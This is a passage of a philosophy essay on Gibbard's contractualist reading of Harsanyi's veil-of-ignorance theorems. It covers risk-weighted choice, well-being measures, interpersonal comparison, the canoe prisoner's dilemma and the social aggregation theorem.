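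A better reason for doubting Harsanyi's set-up is that the chooser has no basis for assigning probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reject this objection as "spurious", but Buchak (2017) gives the most helpful reply in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*. She treats the equal chances as a way of giving everyone's interests the same weight in advance. On this view, the chooser is not estimating anything and needs no evidence, so Rawls's point about evidence doesn't apply.

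The reply creates a problem for Gibbard, because it makes the equal chances a moral assumption. As Lenman explained, Rawls designed his veil to represent a conception of justice that he already found plausible. If Harsanyi's veil represents a conception of equal concern, both men have built a view of fairness into the choice, and the theorem can't be used to decide between them.

### Playing safe behind the veil

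Someone could accept the equal chances and still be cautious. Buchak asks what would follow if the people behind the veil gave extra weight to what happens in the worse positions. In her theory, a chooser has a risk function, r, which sets how much weight to give a benefit that arrives with probability p. With two equally likely positions, the value of an arrangement is

lower level + r(½) × (higher level − lower level).

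If r(½) is ½, this is the ordinary average. If it is 0, only the worse position counts, as in maximin. A moderately cautious chooser might have r(p) = p², so that r(½) is ¼. For Ida and Jay this gives:

- structure A: 1 + ¼ × 8 = 3;
- structure B: 3 + ¼ × 2 = 3½.

This chooser prefers B, as does anyone whose r(½) is less than 1/3.

In a larger society, the chooser starts with the lowest level and adds the gain from each level to the next, multiplied by r(p), where p is the share of people who reach at least the higher level. Buchak gives the example of a policy that leaves 20% of people at level 1, 50% at 4, 29% at 6 and 1% at 7. Its average is 4.01, slightly better than a policy that puts everyone at 4. With r(p) = p², the unequal policy is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, so the equal policy is clearly better.

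Buchak thinks people can differ in how cautious they are without being irrational. She therefore needs a reason to assign everyone behind the veil the same attitude to risk, and she finds it in the choices we make for other people. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would help a pulled muscle a little and do nothing for a spasm. He might reasonably choose heat for himself, but Buchak says we should choose ice for him if we don't know his attitude to risk.

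She concludes that when we choose for people whose attitudes we don't know, we should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. The resulting view, which she calls relative prioritarianism, gives some weight to everyone and more to people who are worse off than others. She also uses it to explain the separateness of persons, since it lets people take larger risks with their own lives without letting anyone impose such trade-offs between different people.

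Gibbard takes coherence to require maximizing expected value, so he would call Buchak's chooser incoherent. The roulette case doesn't show that the chooser is incoherent. Suppose a player weights a chance p of survival by r(p) = p², and let survival with all one's money have value 1 and death value 0. With one bullet, refusing to pay is worth (5/6)² = 25/36, so the player would give up at most 11/36 of the value of survival to remove it. With four bullets, refusing is worth (1/3)² = 1/9. Paying to remove one raises the chance of survival to 1/2, which has a weight of (1/2)² = 1/4. The player would therefore pay until survival was worth only 4/9, giving up 5/9, which is more than in the one-bullet case.

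This cautious player therefore pays more in the four-bullet game, in line with orthodox theory. After surviving the first stage of the two-stage game, the player faces two bullets, and refusing to pay is worth (4/6)², which is again 4/9. The player has accepted every step of the argument and still prefers structure B. Gibbard says the clearest case for the orthodox view is in the economist Peter Hammond's work on sequences of decisions, but he doesn't explain Hammond's argument.

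Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, shows that Buchak's view has a problem of its own. When the results of a policy are uncertain, her method can recommend a choice that goes against the preferences of every rational individual concerned. To illustrate, suppose a safe policy gives Ann 4 and Bob 9, while a risky policy gives Bob 8 and gives Ann a coin toss between 2 and 8. If Ann and Bob both have r(p) = p², Ann values the coin toss at 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3½, so she prefers the safe policy. Bob also prefers it, since it gives him 9 rather than 8.

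Behind the veil, the safe policy is worth 4 + ¼ × 5 = 5¼. The risky one offers a 1/4 chance of 2 and a 3/4 chance of 8, so it is worth 2 + (¾)² × 6, or about 5.4. A chooser who applies r to these combined chances picks the risky policy, although Ann and Bob each judge it worse for themselves. If they complained, it would be odd to reply that they would have agreed to it behind the veil.

In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) criticizes Buchak for a different reason, arguing that the equal-chance assumption she shares with Harsanyi is untenable. His criticism also bears on Gibbard's argument. Nebel's criticism, by contrast, gives Gibbard some reason to keep expected value. But until Gibbard has a full defence of coherence, the preference for A over B depends on a contested theory of rational choice as well as on the veil.

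### Taking complaints one at a time

Scanlon thinks the mistake comes before anyone chooses a decision rule. In his essay for Sen and Williams's collection, he distinguishes two ways of using a veil. It can help people check whether a principle is acceptable from every position, including the worst. Or it can replace the people in those positions with one self-interested person who asks which gamble to take. Scanlon accepts only the first use, because a principle could be a good bet for this one person even if the people who lose under it could reasonably reject it. He makes this criticism of both Harsanyi's argument and Rawls's argument for maximin.

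Scanlon's own method compares the objection each person could make to a principle with the objections others could make to the alternatives. Suppose one arrangement gives a hundred people 21 each and one person 10, while another gives all 101 people 20. The unequal arrangement has the greater total, 2,110 against 2,020, so Harsanyi's chooser prefers it. But under the equal arrangement, the person with 10 would have 10 more, and each of the others would have only 1 less. That person's objection to the unequal arrangement is therefore stronger than the objection any one of the hundred could make to the equal one.

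This method doesn't always favour equality. Under A, Jay has 2 less than he could have had, and under B, Ida has 4 less. If only the size of the loss counts, Ida has the stronger complaint. To favour B, one has to add that a complaint is stronger when it comes from someone who is badly off.

The method has trouble with cases in which the number of people seems to matter. Gibbard (2012) discusses one in *Five Girls on a Rock*, a review of Derek Parfit's book *On What Matters*. Five girls are stranded on one rock and a sixth is alone on another, and a rescuer can reach only one rock. Each girl has the same complaint about being left to die. Gibbard reports that Scanlon thinks numbers don't count in what we owe to each other, so we don't owe it to the five to rescue them rather than the one. Gibbard finds this implausible. A girl who didn't know which of the six she was would have a 5/6 chance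 of living if the rescuer went to the five, and a 1/6 chance if the rescuer went to the one.

But the same arithmetic seems to justify killing. In the same review, Gibbard considers five hospital patients who will die without transplants, and a healthy young man, in for a check-up, whose organs would save all five. Some followers of Kant say killing him would break a contract that everyone would have ratified. Gibbard asks why people wouldn't ratify a system that "maximises everyone's chances", since the young man might have been the one who needed an organ. If each person is equally likely to be any of the six, such a system again raises the chance of survival from 1/6 to 5/6.

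He doesn't recommend the system, pointing out that surviving unscathed is better than surviving with a transplant, and that a practice of killing people for their organs would spread fear and mistrust. This answer fits the "You'd have agreed" retort well. The retort is a defense of established practices, so people behind the veil have to consider what it would be like to live where everyone knows that a check-up can be fatal. A secret killing wouldn't be part of an established practice, so the retort doesn't cover it.

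Many people will still feel that the answer gives the wrong reason, because it makes the wrong done to the young man depend on how other patients would react. Gibbard responds that Kantians must explain why killing is worse than letting someone die, not just assume it. Lenman mentions the philosopher Gilbert Harman's less flattering explanation of the intuition that killing is worse. Prosperous and powerful people have had more to fear from attack than from starvation, and they may have had more than their share of influence on common moral ideas. If so, the intuition may deserve less trust, though the explanation doesn't show that it is mistaken.

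Lenman's own objection uses a less dramatic example than killing. Suppose that in one outcome you have 9 units of fun and I have none, and in another we each have 4, which is still a good amount. The first outcome has the greater total, so people behind the veil who wanted only to maximize their expected fun would choose it. Lenman thinks this makes the veil look like a poor model of fair agreement.

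One reply is that Gibbard doesn't have to add up fun. Suppose the value of fun to the chooser is the square root of its amount, so that each extra bit matters less. The unequal outcome is then worth 3 + 0 and the equal one 2 + 2, so the chooser prefers equality. Lenman anticipates this reply and says we can ask the question again with whatever the scale finally measures in place of fun. If 9, 0, 4 and 4 are already values on the chooser's own scale, the chooser would prefer an even chance of 9 or 0 to a certain 4. Lenman can grant this and still deny that it justifies an outcome in which one person has everything and the other has nothing.

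Some evidence suggests that his reaction is common. Buchak cites a study by Eric Nord in which people judged how health benefits should be shared. They gave the interests of the worst-off about five times as much weight as those of the best-off, but most of them were much less cautious about risks to a single person. A widespread intuition can still be mistaken, as in the roulette case. But people who take a gamble for themselves and refuse to impose its results on others contradict themselves only if they already accept that the two choices should match.

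In a note to the second lecture, Gibbard acknowledges that the political philosopher Brian Barry questioned whether Harsanyi's first theorem has any moral significance. Gibbard replies only that, to his moral sensibility, it does.

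## What counts as a person's good

Harsanyi's theorem adds up numbers, and the numbers in the table for Ida and Jay were simply assumed. Under structure A, Ida has 9 and Jay has 1, for a total of 10. Under structure B, they have 5 and 3, for a total of 8. If we double every number on Jay's scale, the totals become 9 + 2 = 11 for A and 5 + 6 = 11 for B, so A is no longer better. If we triple Jay's numbers, B has the higher total, 14 to 12.

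Jay's own choices can't show which scale is right, because someone who maximizes expected value makes the same choices on all three. The size of his unit compared with Ida's matters, but adding a constant to his numbers would be harmless, since it would raise both totals by the same amount. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008) that utilitarians must be able to compare one person's gains and losses with another's. The argument from the veil therefore needs a measure of benefit whose unit means the same for everyone.

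### Why preferences do not supply the measure

In the tradition Harsanyi worked in, a person's good depends on their preferences, and the risks they would take show how strong those preferences are. Gibbard gives the example of someone who wants to cross a street to buy a chocolate bar. If they would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of a car killing them on the way, the chocolate benefits them a millionth as much as death would harm them.

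Some preferences rest on mistakes, as when someone wants a medicine that will make them worse. Gibbard considers this problem manageable, because we can ask what the person would prefer if they were well informed and had thought it over. It is harder to separate what people want for themselves from what they want for others. Any decent person cares about other people and about fairness. If we counted these preferences as part of each person's own good, someone with many devoted relatives would in effect count several times.

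People may also differ in what they want at the most basic level. Gibbard dislikes asparagus and his wife loves it, but both want to enjoy their food, so he can agree that asparagus would be good for him if he had her tastes. A harder case came up when he lived in Ghana, where people told him that having a big funeral was very important to them. He could understand wanting to be loved, respected and missed, but he thought that people might still disagree, after careful thought, about whether anything that happens after their death matters for their own sake.

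He adds this disagreement to the example of Ida and Jay. Ida wants a big funeral, and she gets one under A but not under B. The funeral accounts for 4 of her 9 units under A. Jay knows that he would want it too if he turned out to be Ida. Behind the veil, though, he doesn't care whether he would get it, because he wouldn't be around to enjoy it or miss it. They therefore value the possibilities differently:

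| | Structure A | Structure B |
|---|---|---|
| Ida's value for being Ida | 9 | 5 |
| Ida's value for being Jay | 1 | 3 |
| Ida's average | 5 | 4 |
| Jay's value for being Ida | 5 | 5 |
| Jay's value for being Jay | 1 | 3 |
| Jay's average | 3 | 4 |

Ida would choose A, and Jay would choose B. If A is in force, Jay can complain about his position, and nobody can truthfully reply that he would have agreed to A. If B is in force, someone can complain on the late Ida's behalf that she had no funeral, and nobody can truthfully reply that she would have agreed to B. Gibbard credits this objection to the philosopher David Gauthier, the economist Kotaro Suzumura and others.

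One solution is to let Ida judge her own good, as the Principle of Acceptance in Harsanyi's argument requires. Jay would then have to replace his 5 with a 9, and both would choose A. But Rawls pointed out that what people want depends partly on the society they grow up in. Under a different social structure, Ida might never have cared about funerals. If people behind the veil used whatever preferences each structure would produce, a society could improve its score by teaching its members to want only what it could easily provide.

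Rawls proposed to measure people's shares of primary social goods instead. These are things such as income and opportunities, which a rational person wants whatever else they want. Gibbard thinks Rawls never gave an adequate basis for the index this requires. Rawls's theory compares the life prospects of people in the worst starting positions, and those prospects are uncertain. To evaluate them, we need to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

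### Scanlon's doubts about well-being

Scanlon's objection is more basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* names him and Moore as the authors of significant challenges to the whole notion of what is good for a person. In a lecture at Gibbard's own university, Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, argued that philosophers expect one notion to play three roles:

1. It guides a rational person's choices when nobody else is affected.
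2. It is what a friend or parent has reason to promote.
3. It is the basis on which moral argument takes the person's interests into account.

Philosophers usually treat the role of well-being in a person's own choices as primary. On this view, people want well-being regardless of morality, so moral theory can start from it without making moral assumptions.

Scanlon thinks well-being plays little role in a person's own choices. Someone can explain why they listen to music by saying that they enjoy it. They could truthfully add that enjoyment makes their life better, but this would be strange, because the enjoyment was already reason enough. Someone else might study mathematics because its questions are deep and important. Success will make their life better, but that isn't why the work is worth doing. When people look closely at their own well-being, Scanlon says, "it largely disappears,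 leaving only the values that make it up".

People also don't need to decide where their own well-being stops. Good parents feel a loss to their children as a loss to themselves, without having to work out how much of it is their own. A theory that counts the satisfaction of every desire would need such a boundary. Scanlon imagines wanting a distant star to contain certain elements, or wanting a stranger he admires to succeed, and thinks neither outcome would make his own life better. Ida's funeral is close to this boundary, which helps explain why she and Jay can't settle its value by examining their preferences more carefully.

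The line between a person's well-being and their other aims matters more to a friend or parent, who wants to benefit the person, but it doesn't always decide what they should do. Scanlon thinks that if someone has good reason to become an artist or a labour organizer, their family may have reason to help, even though another career would give that person greater well-being.

In moral argument, people mostly use measures designed for a moral purpose, such as Rawls's primary goods and Sen's "capability sets". Capability sets cover what a person is able to do or be, such as being healthy and taking part in social life. Two people can have the same capabilities while one is much happier and more successful, because such measures cover only what social institutions are responsible for providing. General principles can't simply refer to well-being instead, because it depends heavily on success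 in a person's main aims, and those who choose the principles don't know what everyone's aims will be. They must decide whether to promote success in people's aims, whatever these are, or to provide particular things such as health and education, and Scanlon regards that decision as a moral one. *Well-Being from One Economist's Perspective*, a response to his lecture, largely agrees with him.

If Scanlon is right, the argument from the veil includes an unjustified step. Behind the veil, people ask what to choose for their own sake. Harsanyi then uses the answer to decide how much each person's interests should count in morality. He can do this only if "a person's good" means the same thing in both questions.

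### Gibbard's definition and whether it is empty

Gibbard accepts much of this criticism, including that we can't determine a person's good from their preferences. He starts with the plan for living with others that he built from the "You'd have agreed" retort, in which people behind the veil choose what promises most for their own good. He then takes a person's good to be whatever fills the place of the word "good" in the right plan of this form. This reverses the usual order, in which we first work out what a person's good is and then build a morality on it.

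Thinking that there is such a thing as a person's good therefore means having plans of this form. What that good consists in is a further question about how to plan, and someone who thinks it consists in happiness has plans in which happiness plays that role. On this view, when Ida and Jay disagree about funerals, they disagree about how much weight to give funerals in the terms on which they live together.

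Gibbard adds that some notion of advantage is hard to avoid, because people often object to a social order for putting someone at an unfair disadvantage. If relying on the notion of a person's good makes the retort senseless, it makes that objection senseless too. This argument is a fair reply to complaints about disadvantage, but not to the complaint that a practice insults someone or violates their rights.

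The definition may seem to make the utilitarian conclusion true by stipulation. It leaves a lot open, including the weight of Ida's funeral. If that weight is *f*, the total for A is 5 + *f* + 1 and the total for B is 8, so A is better if *f* is more than 2. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help to decide what *f* is.

Some views that seem to rival utilitarianism are also utilitarian if we measure a person's good on a suitable scale. Someone who prefers B to A because B is more equal could say, as in the reply to Lenman about fun, that each further unit adds less to a person's good. If a person's good is the natural logarithm of the number in the original table, B has a greater total than A, 2.7 compared with 2.2.

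But this doesn't work for every view. Take Buchak's cautious chooser, with r(p) = p², and a society of three people. The value of an arrangement is then 5/9 of the lowest level, plus 3/9 of the middle level, plus 1/9 of the highest. Suppose a policy could give the first two people either 2 and 6 or 3 and 4, without affecting the third person at all:

- if the third person is at 0, the policies are worth 12/9 and 13/9, so the chooser prefers 3 and 4;
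- if the third person is at 10, they are worth 38/9 and 37/9, so the chooser prefers 2 and 6.

If the choice between two people depends on how well off an unaffected third person is, no scale for measuring each person's good can represent that choice as a comparison of sums. The third person would add the same amount to both sums and so couldn't change which is greater. The utilitarian conclusion therefore excludes any view on which choices depend on an unaffected person in this way. But the conclusion is a claim about the form of morality, and it is much weaker than the classical utilitarians' claim that people should maximize happiness.

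The definition may also fit nothing. Gibbard says he has not shown that Scanlon is incoherent in rejecting plans of this form.

### Interests and impersonal goods

In his third lecture, Gibbard argues for a common goal-scale without assuming that people have a "good". When he asks what would go into that scale, he speaks of a person's interests instead. Suffering is his clearest example. If an action would make you suffer, the fact that the suffering is yours gives you a reason to want the social contract to count it against the action. If the contract counts it for that reason, avoiding the suffering is one of your interests. Prestige, honour, integrity and recognition after death are more puzzling, but if the contract gives them weight in themselves, it will presumably do so for the sake of the person concerned. The same would be true of Ida's funeral.

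The contract might also include impersonal goods, such as the diversity of species. Moore treated all goods as impersonal, including pleasure. Gibbard thinks this is far from the spirit of contractualism, in which a person who rejects an arrangement must point to something worth wanting from their own standpoint.

Gibbard mentions several things that might count as a person's interests. Enjoyment and freedom from suffering are obvious candidates, although Rawls left even these off his list of primary goods. The philosopher James Griffin also suggested accomplishment, understanding, deep personal relations, autonomy and liberty. Gibbard doesn't decide whether these are worth wanting for their own sake or only because they reliably bring great pleasure.

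Coherence doesn't require a goal-scale to have separate parts, so Gibbard has to assume that the scale adds up the weights of separate considerations. The rest is then trivial, since every consideration is either person-based or impersonal.

This assumption is less restrictive than it looks. Moore thought the greatest goods were "organic wholes", such as pleasure in a genuine friendship, which can be worth more than the pleasure and the friendship separately. Gibbard could treat such a whole as a single consideration with its own weight. Someone who cares about equality could do much the same. Suppose the contract treats inequality as an impersonal bad and subtracts half a unit for each unit of difference between Ida and Jay. In the original table, A then scores 10 − 4 = 6 and B scores 8 − 1 = 7. The scale still adds up considerations, but it ranks B, the more equal structure, higher. The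 third lecture therefore leaves room for a direct concern with equality, unlike the second, in which only the total of people's good counts.

### Comparing the interests of different people

Whatever people's interests are, the contract must sometimes favor one person's over another's. Gibbard imagines one person who thrives on controversy and another who thrives on dogma. A rule can give the first freedom to speak or protect the second from offence, but it can't do both. To compare the two interests, he asks what to prefer if one is equally likely to be like either person. If it is better to be free to speak when one is like the first person than to be protected when one is like the second, the first person's interest is stronger. He thinks anyone could reasonably reject a contract that gave their interests less weight than this comparison supports.

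The same method can provide the missing unit. Suppose the two options are equally attractive only when the chance of being the second person is twice the chance of being the first. Freedom for the first person then counts twice as much as protection for the second.

Harsanyi compared people in a similar way, using what he called extended preferences. These are preferences between lives, where each life includes the character and tastes of the person who lives it. He believed that everyone would have the same extended preferences. He argued that every difference in taste has a cause, and that people would agree once they included those causes in the comparison.

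Broome rejects this in his chapter of the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues. He values philosophy more than economics, so he prefers a philosopher's life, with a philosopher's values, to an economist's life with an economist's values. He expects that many economists have the opposite preference. Something must have caused the difference, but knowing the cause doesn't give either side a reason to change its mind.

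Broome also examines how Harsanyi compared a new car for himself with a new sailboat for a friend. Harsanyi asked how much he would benefit from the boat if he had his friend's skill and love of sailing. That question assumes there are facts about how much each person benefits that don't depend on anyone's preferences. Broome concludes that preferences alone can't support comparisons between people, so utilitarians need some other account of what is good for people.

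This conclusion suits Gibbard better than Harsanyi. Gibbard asks what *to* prefer in case one is like each person, and does not assume that everyone already prefers the same thing. But he does assume that the question has one answer for everyone, and he calls this a difficult issue that he won't try to address in the lectures. Ida and Jay would answer it differently, and Rawls's problem of how such people can live together remains. The comparison has also become part of moral thinking, as Scanlon said measures of well-being usually are.

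### Whether choices among lotteries measure welfare

Even if we could compare people's welfare, we could still ask whether we are adding the right numbers. Harsanyi took his from choices among lotteries, using the theory of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Sen objected in 1976 that their theory only ranks lotteries, and the economist John Weymark later made the argument precise. Many scales represent the same ranking, and the one that lets us calculate expected values is convenient but need not measure welfare. In an example from Fleurbaey and colleagues, a person's welfare is the cube of their number on Harsanyi's scale. If this is true of everyone, Harsanyi's sum adds the cube roots of their welfare, but utilitarians want to maximize the sum of welfare itself.

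John Roemer, an economist and political theorist, gives an example in the same volume. Alicia cares only about her welfare, and a sum of money x gives her a welfare of √x. She is usually gloomy, but she enjoys taking risks, and facing a lottery cheers her up so much that her welfare from it is the square root of its expected payout. An even chance of 100 or nothing gives her a welfare of √50, or about 7.1, although the average of her welfare from 100 and from nothing is 5.

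Alicia always chooses the lottery with the highest expected payout, so a payout of x has value x on Harsanyi's scale. Suppose that the welfare she gets from it is √x, and that Bogdan is exactly like her. An impartial chooser, equally likely to be either of them, can give 102 to Alicia and nothing to Bogdan, or 50 to each. If their scales count equally, the chooser adds up the money and picks the unequal division, because 102 is more than 100. But the unequal division produces total welfare of √102 + 0, or about 10.1, while the equal division produces √50 + √50, or about 14.1. Roemer concludes that Harsanyi's chooser is not a utilitarian.

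Broome calls this "the standard objection" and is not convinced by it. He thinks we have no clear idea of *how much* better one life is than another until we construct one, and that choices among lotteries are the most natural material for doing so. Suppose someone is indifferent between a middling outcome and a gamble with one chance in three of the best outcome and two chances in three of the worst. Two chances of the loss from middling to worst then balance one chance of the gain from middling to best, so it is natural to treat the gain as twice as large. Broome compares this to weighing, where we take an object to weigh two pounds because it balances two one-pound objects.

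The dispute is about whether there is a fact about how much welfare people have that doesn't depend on what they would choose. Roemer stipulates that there is, and if he is right, his example succeeds. Economists disagree as well. In the same volume, Charles Blackorby, David Donaldson and Weymark see no good reason to assume that welfare matches Harsanyi's scale, while Claude d'Aspremont and Philippe Mongin believe it is the right scale to use.

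Gibbard's definition puts him closer to Broome. If a person's good is whatever people should go by when they choose for their own sake behind the veil, the numbers measure how much each difference should matter to that choice, and there is no separate amount of welfare that they could fail to match. He also isn't bound by the choices Alicia makes in ordinary life, because he asks what to prefer in case one is Alicia. She likes lotteries because facing them cheers her up. But nobody actually stands behind the veil, so nobody gets that thrill, and Bogdan with nothing has a welfare of 0. That is a good reason to prefer the equal division, but to give it, Gibbard has to rely on a judgment about what is worth wanting, which neither Alicia's choices nor the theorem would supply.

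## The argument for a common set of aims

In his third lecture, Gibbard sets aside the notion of a person's good and asks what form the ideal social contract would take. It might let people pursue separate aims, within limits that protect everyone else, or it might give everyone the same aims, which people would have to negotiate. Gibbard argues that the first kind of contract is incoherent.

### Two readings of the kingdom of ends

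Gibbard connects the choice with Immanuel Kant's "kingdom of ends", an ideal community whose members live under laws that each wills. Most interpreters think the members pursue their own ends within limits that leave room for the ends of others. But one could imagine a more utilitarian community, in which each member adopts everyone's ends and gives them equal weight. People would still spend much of their time on their own projects, because they are usually in the best position to advance them. Gibbard accepts that Kant didn't mean this, but asks whether the ideal makes systematic sense in any other way.

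Gibbard examines the first kind of contract by supposing that people have adopted it and keep it willingly. If they do so rationally, their plans are coherent, so each person acts to maximize expected value on some scale, called their goal-scale.

A person's goal-scale doesn't measure their own good or show what they would pursue if there were no contract. For example, it will put great weight on not killing other people, even when a murder would go undetected and would advance much that the murderer has reason to want. Some economists would call it a "utility scale", but Gibbard avoids the term because "my utility" sounds too much like "my good".

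The definition lets Gibbard avoid the question of how much of a parent's concern for a child is self-interested, which he thinks may have no clear answer. A father wants his child to live both because the child brings him joy and because he has a parent's responsibilities. Both reasons affect what he does, so both belong in his goal-scale.

In Gibbard's sense, two people share a goal-scale only if they would rank every prospect in the same order. Two fathers can accept the same principle, "put your own children first", and still have different goal-scales. Each acts to keep his own children alive, so they are trying to bring about different things.

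Gibbard's scale also turns the contract's limits into weights, which some contractualists would object to. A large enough gain could outweigh any weight against killing, and a small enough chance of killing someone could make that weight negligible. A person who treats the rule as absolute, and won't accept any risk of breaking it, violates a condition of expected utility theory called continuity. The argument doesn't apply to such a person unless Gibbard can show that they are incoherent.

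### The canoe case as a prisoner's dilemma

Gibbard objects that people who act on separate goal-scales can all do worse by their own standards. He doesn't put numbers on the canoe case, but numbers make the objection clearer. Take the version in which each father is equally likely to be the one on the bank, choosing whether to save his own child or the absent father's two. Suppose the contract requires fathers to care about other people's children but lets them favour their own. Each father counts the death of his own child as a loss of 3 and that of another man's child as a loss of 1.

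If the father on the bank saves his own child, the other two die, a loss of 2 on his scale and 6 on the absent father's. If he saves the other two, his own child dies, a loss of 3 on his scale and 1 on the absent father's. So on his own scale, he should save his own child.

Before the accident, neither father knows which position he will be in. The table gives their expected losses, with the first father's loss listed first:

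| | Second father would favour his own | Second father would save the most |
|---|---|---|
| First father would favour his own | 4, 4 | 1.5, 4.5 |
| First father would save the most | 4.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

For example, if both fathers would favour their own, each has an even chance of losing 2 or 6, for an average of 4. If only the first father would favour his own, he loses 2 when he is on the bank and 1 when he is away, for an average of 1.5.

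Whatever the second father would do, the first expects to lose less by favouring his own child. He loses 4 rather than 4.5 if the second father also favours his own, and 1.5 rather than 2 if the second father doesn't. The same is true of the second father. But if both favour their own children, each expects to lose 4, whereas each would expect to lose only 2 if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

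Each father calculates correctly and gives his own children all the extra weight the contract allows. Gibbard thinks this waste makes the contract reasonable to reject. He asks, if a man's children matter so much to him, "why agree to less than best prospects for their being saved?"

Now suppose the fathers adopt the average of their two scales as a common goal-scale. Each child's death then counts as a loss of 2, because one father counts it as 3 and the other as 1. Two deaths are worse than one on this scale, so whoever is on the bank saves the two children in the near canoe. This lowers each father's expected loss on his original scale to 2.

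Gibbard also describes a version with both fathers present, one on each bank. Each father has two children in the canoe farther from him, and can save either one of them or both of the other man's. With the same weights, the losses are:

| | Second father favours his own | Second father saves the nearest two |
|---|---|---|
| First father favours his own | 4, 4 | 2, 6 |
| First father saves the nearest two | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |

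If both save the nearest two, no child dies. If only the first father favours his own, he rescues a child whom the second father would have reached anyway, and the second father's two children die. Each father therefore does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Fathers who trust each other can reach the best result even though each cares more about his own children, so their separate aims do no harm.

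Different goal-scales needn't do harm on the single bank either. If each father counts his own child's death as only 1.5, saving his own child means a loss of 2 from the other two deaths, while saving the other two means a loss of 1.5. He therefore saves the two, as he would on the common scale, even though the fathers' goal-scales still differ.

Gibbard sometimes says only that diverging goal-scales *can* lead to prisoner's dilemmas, but elsewhere says that the result *must* be self-frustrating. The stronger claim is more plausible when people face many different choices. Suppose the man on the bank can either try to save his own child, with an 80% chance of success, or save the other father's child for certain. If he gives his own child's life a weight of 1.5 and the other child's a weight of 1, trying to save his own is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to him, and saving the other is worth 1. He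 therefore tries to save his own. If both fathers would do this, each has an expected loss of 1.5, compared with 1.25 if both would choose the certain rescue.

The fathers are like two traders who value the same goods at different rates and haven't yet made an exchange that would benefit them both. The difference may not show in a single choice, but over a lifetime of varied choices, people with different goal-scales will probably miss some gains they could both have had. How much they lose depends on how far their scales diverge, and a small loss might be worth accepting if it allows people to love their own children more.

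### Harsanyi's second theorem

Gibbard generalizes the lesson of the canoe case by adapting a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Economists call it the social aggregation theorem. Unlike Harsanyi's first theorem, it doesn't ask anyone to imagine being someone else. It has three conditions:

1. Each person's prospects can be coherently ranked by how good they are for that person.
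2. Prospects can also be coherently ranked by how good they are morally.
3. If one prospect is better than another for everyone, it is morally better. This is the prospective Pareto condition.

Harsanyi concluded that the moral value of a prospect is a weighted sum of its values to individuals. His proof used a slightly different version of the third condition, under which two prospects are equally good morally if they are equally good for everyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the reasoning with an example in which fruit is divided between two people, Ann and Bob.

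Let W(a, b) be the moral value of an outcome that is worth a to Ann and b to Bob, and let W(0, 0) = 0. Compare two tosses of a fair coin:

- in the first, heads gives Ann a and Bob b, and tails gives them both 0;
- in the second, heads gives Ann a and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob b.

Either toss is worth ½a to Ann and ½b to Bob. The tosses are equally good for both people, so they are equally good morally. Since the moral ranking is coherent, the value of each toss is the average of the values of its two results:

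½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b).

It follows that W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). When Bob gets 0 whatever happens, only Ann has anything at stake, so moral value must be proportional to her value. W(a, 0) is therefore a constant times a and, by the same reasoning, W(0, b) is a constant times b. These constants are the weights, and they are positive if we also assume that a prospect is morally better whenever it is better for someone and worse for no one.

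Gibbard presents the theorem as a challenge to anyone who wants a non-utilitarian social contract. They must evaluate prospects incoherently, give some people more weight than others, or prefer one prospect even though another is better for everyone.

Critics have rejected some of these conditions. The first toss always leaves Ann and Bob with the same result if a and b are equal, while the second always leaves one of them with nothing. Someone who cares about equal results may prefer the first, and so reject the Pareto condition for uncertain prospects. Other critics reject the condition that the moral ranking be coherent. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, and it doesn't matter morally whether Ann or Bob gets it. It may still seem fairer to toss a coin than to give the dose to Ann. But a coherent ranking can't put the toss above both results, because the toss's value is the average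 of their two equal values. This is the standard example of an objection to the axioms of expected utility theory for which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite the economist Peter Diamond.

In the third lecture, Gibbard replaces each person's good with their goal-scale. The first condition is then true by definition, because people who keep the contract rationally have coherent plans. The prospective Pareto condition rules out a social arrangement if some alternative is higher on everyone's goal-scale. Gibbard regards the remaining condition, that social choice be coherent, as open to question, and his variant of the theorem doesn't need it.

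### From an undominated result to a common scale

The variant concerns a single, fixed set of options. Its proof, in the appendix to the lectures, is a standard one in economics:

1. List every combination of complete contingency plans that people could follow together.
2. Work out what each combination would be worth, in expectation, on each person's goal-scale. With two people, this gives a point (x, y) on a graph. Gibbard assumes for this purpose that everyone assigns the same probabilities.
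3. Choose any undominated point. No feasible point is higher on one person's scale without being lower on the other's, so there are none above and to the right of it.
4. Suppose the set of feasible points is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of them never leaves the set. A straight line through the chosen point then separates the feasible set from the region above and to the right.
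5. This line has an equation of the form wx + vy = c, in which neither w nor v is negative. No feasible point gives wx + vy a value greater than c. If people count the first goal-scale with weight w and the second with weight v, the chosen point therefore comes out highest.

When the edge of the feasible set is a smooth curve, the line in step 4 is the tangent at the chosen point. Suppose the feasible set is a quarter of a circle with radius 10, so that x² + y² is at most 100. The point (6, 8) is on the edge, because 36 + 64 = 100. The tangent there is 3x + 4y = 50, and every other feasible point gives a smaller value of 3x + 4y. For instance, (8, 6) gives 48, (0, 10) gives 40 and (10, 0) gives 30. A common goal-scale with weights of 3 and 4 therefore ranks (6, 8) highest.

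The proof fails if the feasible set isn't convex. Suppose two people can reach only (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The last point is undominated, but no weighted sum ranks it highest. With equal weights of 1, it scores 8 and the others score 10. If the weights are unequal but still sum to 2, it still scores 8, and the point that favours the person with more weight scores more than 10.

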